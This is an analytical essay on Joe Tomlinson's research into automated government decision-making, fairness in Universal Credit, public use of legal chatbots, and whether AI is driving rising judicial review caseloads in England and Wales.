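Maxwell and Tomlinson saw a pattern in these cases. The Home Office introduced a system to save time and money, with little evidence that it would work and little thought about whom it might harm. When it went wrong, officials did too little to repair the damage, and courts had to improvise remedies using principles that judges had developed for human decision-makers. Maxwell and Tomlinson concluded that government needed a precautionary approach that would let the public benefit from automation without exposing individuals to what the University of York's announcement of the book (2022) called "unacceptable risks".

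Precaution in this sense means that a department should look for serious risks before it relies on a system and should not treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. It does not require a ban. It would have meant giving students accused on the basis of voice recognition a way to respond before they lost their visas, and testing the effect of nationality in the visa tool before using it to sort millions of people.

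Caution about automation also has drawbacks. In *Information Law and Automated Governance*, Lord Sales (2023), a Supreme Court judge, accepted that government had good reasons to automate, namely speed, efficiency and cost, but warned of problems. In a 2024 speech, he added that imaginative use of the technology could make administration more responsive to individual needs. The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram (2022) go further in *Rule by Automation*, arguing that automation can make people freer and more equal by removing the discretion that would otherwise give officials power over them.

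These arguments are strongest against delaying the Settlement Scheme. Its checks spared many people from collecting years of payslips, and a caseworker could still consider other evidence when the checks failed. A long delay would have left millions of people uncertain about their right to stay. The visa and marriage tools are different because they left officials' discretion in place and flagged people for officials to suspect. A tool that does this consistently can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The book's argument is therefore persuasive for systems that can start an investigation or take away someone's status, but weaker for those that can only make approval easier.

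### A textbook for unsettled law

Brendan McGurk, a barrister at Monckton Chambers in London, spoke at the book's online launch in January 2022, according to the Public Law Project. In 2025 he and Tomlinson published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Law*, a guide for practising lawyers in England and Wales. It explains the technology and then considers how claimants might use judicial review against automated decisions. It also covers equality, human rights, procurement, data protection and private law, according to Monckton Chambers' *Publication of new practitioners’ text on Artificial Intelligence and Public Law* (2025). This range is useful because someone harmed by an algorithm may have a weak claim in one of these areas and a good one in another.

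Such lawyers had little case law to rely on. Tomlinson and McGurk reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* that more than a hundred tools appeared on the government's transparency register, but very few disputes about them had led to a full judgment. The Law Commission has since taken up the subject and will consider whether Parliament should pass a general statute or make narrower reforms.

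Tomlinson and Thomas (2025), in *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, identified two risks in this shortage of judgments. One is that public bodies will adopt many systems and later discover that they are unlawful, which could force them to rebuild services on a large scale. The other is that a department will come to rely so heavily on a system of doubtful legality that, when a case finally arrives, judges must either accept the system or disrupt a service many people depend on. Tomlinson and McGurk mention a case in which a department openly warned the court that losing could disrupt its operations and cost a great deal. Tomlinson and Thomas suggested bringing more disputes into the open, offering redress outside court and using judges' flexibility over remedies. A court might, for instance, declare a system unlawful but give the department time to replace it.

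Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data have had the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influences the result.

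That exception could be large. An official now reviews every red rating from the marriage tool. In asylum cases, the Home Office has a tool for searching policy and planned to introduce another for summarising cases in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026). An official may be present without exercising much independent judgment, a problem called automation bias, which Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) had already discussed in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Huq would address it through officials' existing duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. He argues that if they rely heavily on an AI recommendation, they should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable.

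## The Administrative Fairness Lab, the York chair and the return to King's

While Tomlinson was writing about automation in immigration, he was also building a research group at York, the Administrative Fairness Lab. He leads it with Jed Meers, a senior lecturer in law there, and it studies how public bodies treat people and what people think of that treatment. The Lab existed by 17 November 2022, when the University of York announced that it had received a major grant from the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research. The university's undated page *Administrative Justice* describes the Lab but still lists Tomlinson as "Dr", which suggests that the Lab is older than his chair.

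He was Professor of Public Law by 17 August 2023, when he published *Whose procedural fairness?* with Eleana Kasoulide, Meers and Simon Halliday. He returned to King's, where he had been a lecturer in 2018, between October 2024 and September 2025. Lab reports from those two months list him first at York, then as Professor of Administrative Law at King's. York's research portal still shows his old post.

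In October 2023 he won a Philip Leverhulme Prize, which the Leverhulme Trust gives to researchers with an international reputation and exceptionally promising careers. It was worth £100,000 over two or three years, and he was the first academic from York Law School to receive one, according to the University of York (2023). He said he had been the first in his family to attend university and had little idea how to pursue a research career. He hoped to spend most of the money on bringing early-career scholars of administrative law to work with him.

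Alongside his posts at King's and Notre Dame, he is a research fellow at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute in London. He leads its Transforming Justice programme with the economists Imran Rasul and Abi Adams. The programme uses law and economics to study how well the justice system performs, according to the University of York. King's College London reports that he also has a four-year Nuffield grant for research on the economics of justice.

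### What makes Universal Credit feel fair

The 2022 grant paid for a study of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Claimants must deal with it continually, mostly online. Earlier research had mostly considered fairness from the officials' side or borrowed ideas from studies of how people judge the police. Tomlinson and his colleagues thought people might expect different things of a benefits website than of a police officer in the street, so they began by asking the people involved.

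The Nuffield Foundation's *Administrative fairness in the digital welfare state* sets out three stages: a literature review and interviews with experts on digital social security; interviews with claimants and advice organisations; and a survey with quasi-experimental tests of what people consider fair. Tomlinson and Meers worked on the project with Halliday, a professor of socio-legal studies at Strathclyde, and two University of Kent academics, the political psychologist Aleksandra Cichocka and the political scientist Ben Seyd.

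In *Administrative Fairness in the Digital Welfare State* (2024), Tomlinson, Halliday and Meers described several competing "logics", or ways of thinking about what makes a procedure legitimate, without ranking them. They wanted to explain why people disagree about digital benefits and to base the survey on these logics.

In *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, Tomlinson, Cichocka and colleagues (2024) then developed a questionnaire from 50 interviews with claimants, welfare rights advisers and officials. They listed 22 qualities that might matter in a procedure and tested questions about these in two pilot surveys, of 290 and 583 claimants. They looked for questions that the same person tended to answer in a similar way, which left 25 statements in five groups. In May 2024 the polling company YouGov put the statements to 1,514 people who were receiving Universal Credit or had done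 so within the past year.

The survey also asked whether claimants trusted the system, accepted its decisions and thought it had treated them fairly. The team combined these answers into a single score for "bureaucratic justice", a term from Jerry Mashaw's work on American disability benefits. They then used regression on data from 1,207 people to estimate the link between each quality and the score while holding the other four constant.

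| Quality | What claimants were asked about | Coefficient |
|---|---|---:|
| Individualised treatment | Whether officials listen and allow for their situation | 0.37 |
| Efficiency | Whether they can reach officials and get prompt replies | 0.23 |
| Dignity | Whether officials treat them with respect and kindness | 0.18 |
| Neutrality | Whether the rules are the same for everyone | 0.18 |
| Usability | Whether it is clear how to claim and update details | 0.09 |

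If two claimants give the same ratings except that one rates individualised treatment a point higher, the model predicts that her overall score will be 0.37 higher. For usability, the difference would be only 0.09. This is an awkward result for a department that focuses much of its design effort on making online services easy to use, though an unusable service would presumably annoy people in other ways too, such as by forcing them to chase officials for help.

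All five qualities mattered whether or not claimants believed they were getting the money they were entitled to, which is some evidence that people don't call a procedure fair simply because it pays them. The team measured individualised treatment with ten statements and usability with only four. Longer measures are often more accurate, which may explain part of the gap between the two. Together, the five qualities accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the overall score, a very high figure for a survey of opinions. Some of it probably reflects general feeling, because a claimant who is angry with the department may mark it down on every question. The survey therefore cannot show how much her opinion would improve if officials answered her messages faster.

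### Sarah's missed appointment

The qualities can also conflict. An official who allows for one claimant's circumstances may treat her differently from the next person, which makes the treatment more individualised but less neutral. Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, asked 2,093 current or former claimants how they would settle two such conflicts.

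The first concerned Sarah, an imaginary claimant who misses an appointment with her work coach, the official who oversees her search for work. She explains why. In one version, the coach cuts her benefit anyway, because the department treats everyone who misses an appointment in the same way. In the other, he uses his discretion and lets her off, although others in similar circumstances have lost money. When respondents were asked which decision was more acceptable, 68 per cent chose discretion and 32 per cent consistency. Support for discretion rose from 56 per cent among people under 30 to 80 per cent among those aged 60 and over. It was also higher among people whose health or disability limited their daily lives a lot (77 per cent) than among those without such limits (62 per cent).

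In the second, claimants were asked to imagine reporting a change in their own circumstances. They could choose an answer within 24 hours with a "moderate" chance of a mistake in their payment, or an answer after a month with a "very low" chance of a mistake. They preferred the slower process by 56 per cent to 44.

Tomlinson and his colleagues concluded that the department's approach might not match claimants' preferences, because there was a credible case that Universal Credit favoured consistency over discretion. The Sarah question is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the discretionary coach is also the lenient one. People may have chosen the outcome they preferred for Sarah rather than the method. A fairer test would add a case in which discretion hurts the claimant, such as a coach who lets most people off but decides to punish her. YouGov also weighted the answers to represent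 UK adults rather than claimants, which makes it harder to say what claimants as a whole think. The result on speed is more convincing because neither option was obviously kinder. It suggests that a large minority would accept more errors in return for a quick decision, a trade-off that automation often involves.

Neither survey compared a digital process with one run by people, so they do not answer the project's original question of how technology itself affects people's sense of fairness. The findings are more useful as a list of what claimants will miss if a department automates badly.

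### Errors that nobody notices

A claimant can also find a procedure fair and still receive the wrong amount. In two 2023 publications, one of them *Whose procedural fairness?*, Tomlinson, Meers and their colleagues had argued that scholars needed to rethink procedural fairness and move beyond approaches centred on the individual. The usual legal protections, such as a hearing, reasons and an appeal, help a person who knows something has gone wrong in her own case, but people harmed by faulty software may not know it. If thousands of them found out and appealed at once, they could overwhelm the tribunals.

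One response in European administrative law proposed two new duties. Before using a system, public bodies would have to control the risks to everyone it might affect. If it later went wrong, they would have to put matters right for everyone affected without waiting for each person to complain. This would have helped people who had already lost out because of the Home Office's visa-rating tool. The proposal still depends on somebody discovering the fault, and a department facing a large bill would have a reason not to look very hard for it.

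Tomlinson's largest grant to date extends the research on individual experience to health care. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, has awarded £2.5 million for a six-year programme on people who seek help for anxiety, depression and other common mental health problems from GPs and similar services. Patients have described struggling with complicated bureaucracy when they were already unwell, according to King's College London's *Law School academic awarded Wellcome Discovery Award for research on mental health* (2025). The programme began in January 2026. The researchers will follow patients over time using surveys and interviews, and ask them to tell their own stories. This should help show whether fair treatment changes what people do afterwards, a question the Universal Credit surveys left open. If patients who feel badly treated drop out of care more often, the study can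 at least establish whether they felt that way before they dropped out.

### Three kinds of question about AI

In September 2026, in King's College London's *Understanding the effects of AI on administrative justice*, Tomlinson divided research on the subject into three parts. The first is how people challenge unjust AI in government, the second is how tribunals and similar bodies might use AI themselves, and the third is how members of the public use it when they deal with those bodies. Most of his earlier work on automation belongs to the first part, including his article with McGurk on whether traditional administrative law could govern decisions made with AI.

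He had become interested in the use of AI by tribunals and complaints bodies before he left York. In a primer for the Nuffield Foundation workshop *AI for Administrative Justice?*, he wrote that researchers had concentrated on the errors AI makes in decisions and much less on how it might improve the way the system runs. His main example was learning from appeals. Officials often repeat the same mistakes, and tribunals correct them one case at a time at considerable expense. The evidence is spread across thousands of rulings that nobody has time to read together. AI could find the patterns and report them to someone with the power to change the department's practice.

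This is more hopeful than the argument he and Maxwell made about immigration, but the two are compatible. A tool that summarises past appeals does not decide anyone's claim, and an official can check its findings against the rulings. The tool would not by itself make a department act on those findings.

Nobody has good evidence yet on which uses of AI tribunals would want. Tomlinson and Susannah Paul of the University of Glasgow are looking for some in a project that runs until 2027. They plan to interview 30 to 40 tribunal users, advisers, administrators and judges about uses of AI that could become feasible in the next decade, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Using AI in administrative tribunals*. They will then present their draft findings at two workshops, one for AI experts and one for experts on the justice system. The project should produce an overview of the uses people in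 tribunals can imagine and a first opinion on which are plausible, but it will not test whether any of the tools work. AI is changing so quickly that a ten-year forecast based on interviews may soon be out of date, though the interviews could still reveal what users and judges would refuse to hand over.

### What people ask chatbots

The Lab also worked with JUSTICE, a legal charity, on what they describe as the first large study of the public's use of chatbots for legal help. Between December 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed 3,287 people through an online panel. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them, about one in six, had used a chatbot for help with it. The proportion was 26 per cent among people aged 18 to 24 and 10 per cent among those aged 55 to 64, although the younger group did not have more legal problems.

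The researchers then asked the 233 to share their conversations, and 77 did. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* shows that they wanted much more than statements of the law. Many asked for help with a letter they had already drafted. A bailiff had contacted one person about council tax on a former home, and they wanted a script for the phone call. Another pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Several wrote that they were frightened.

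Only 6 per cent of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users averaged 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9 per cent compared with 44.6 per cent) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The figures do not show that chatbots kept them away from lawyers, since they may have turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a lawyer.

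People chose which chats to share and may have held back the most private or embarrassing ones. The online panel also left out people who are not online, so the estimate of one in six may be too high for the whole population. The study did not assess whether the chatbots' answers were correct. Many of the disputes were with shops, landlords and employers rather than public bodies, so the study is better evidence of how people use AI for law in general than of how AI affects challenges to government.

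### Is AI filling the courts?

Senior judges were already worried about that effect. In February 2026 Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a lecture that AI could create claims for free and might vastly increase their number. In Australia, Justice Adam Hatcher reported that annual cases at the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, had risen from just over 30,000 to about 44,000 in 2024–25, and he expected at least 50,000 the following year. He thought AI was the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase.

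Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, replied that nobody yet knew if, where or how far AI was responsible for the extra cases. They also wanted to know how AI would be adding cases. A chatbot might tell people that their problem is a legal one, point them to the right tribunal, or write the forms for them. If chatbots mainly tell people about rights they already had, the extra cases partly reflect how many people used to go without a remedy, but if they mainly make long documents effortless to produce, a court might reasonably change its forms.

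The same caution applies to the county courts, where claims rose by 30 per cent between the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the last quarter of 2025. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) points out that this is only a correlation and that the courts were also recovering from the pandemic.

By the autumn Tomlinson had figures on judicial review. He analysed them with Sam Guy, who had used the same Ministry of Justice statistics that March in *Are Judicial Reviews in the Planning Court Taking Too Long?* (2026). Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, counted 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026. If the second half matched it, the year would end with 5,260, compared with 3,647 in 2025 and 2,953 in 2024. That would be a rise of 44 per cent in one year and 78 per cent in two. (The post gives 36 and 56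 per cent, apparently because it divides each difference by the midpoint of the two totals instead of the earlier total.)

Much of the growth was in "civil (other)" claims, which cover subjects such as housing, planning and benefits but not immigration. Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026) reports 890 of these claims between April and June, 52 per cent more than a year earlier, while immigration and asylum claims rose by 28 per cent. The speed of the rise is more unusual than the number of claims, because civil claims often exceeded 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s, long before chatbots.

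Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court, told a meeting of court users in June that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to help them file judicial review claims. Guy and Tomlinson thought this would be striking if true. Judicial review is expensive and difficult to start, so they would have expected AI to have more effect on complaints schemes that cost little or nothing to enter.

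Guy and Tomlinson proposed a test that uses the permission stage, at which a judge stops claims that are not properly arguable. A lawyer will often talk a client out of a hopeless case, but a person using a chatbot may have nobody to give that advice. If AI is behind much of the increase, the new claims may be weaker on average, and judges should be rejecting a larger share of them. They therefore looked at what happened each year to the claims that reached this stage.

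This is a sensible use of public data, but the refusal rate alone could not establish whether AI was having an effect. The rate might rise because more people cannot find a lawyer, because a new policy has provoked many similar claims that fail for the same reason, or because busy judges have become stricter. A steady rate would not rule out an effect either, since AI may help people with good cases as well as bad ones. If judges refuse 700 of 1,000 claims in one year and 980 of 1,400 in the next, the rate is 70 per cent in both years, even if chatbots helped to produce all 400 extra claims.

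Another problem is that most of the newest claims, where any effect of AI should be easiest to see, had not yet reached a decision. Between April and June 2026 the court received about 1,300 applications, but judges granted permission in only 53 cases and refused it in 130.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing claims from people with and without lawyers, or by asking claimants how they prepared their papers. The Fair Work Commission is already changing its forms to require people to disclose any use of AI. A similar question on the judicial review claim form would provide the evidence that the permission figures lack, although some claimants might hide their use of AI if they thought a judge would hold it against them.
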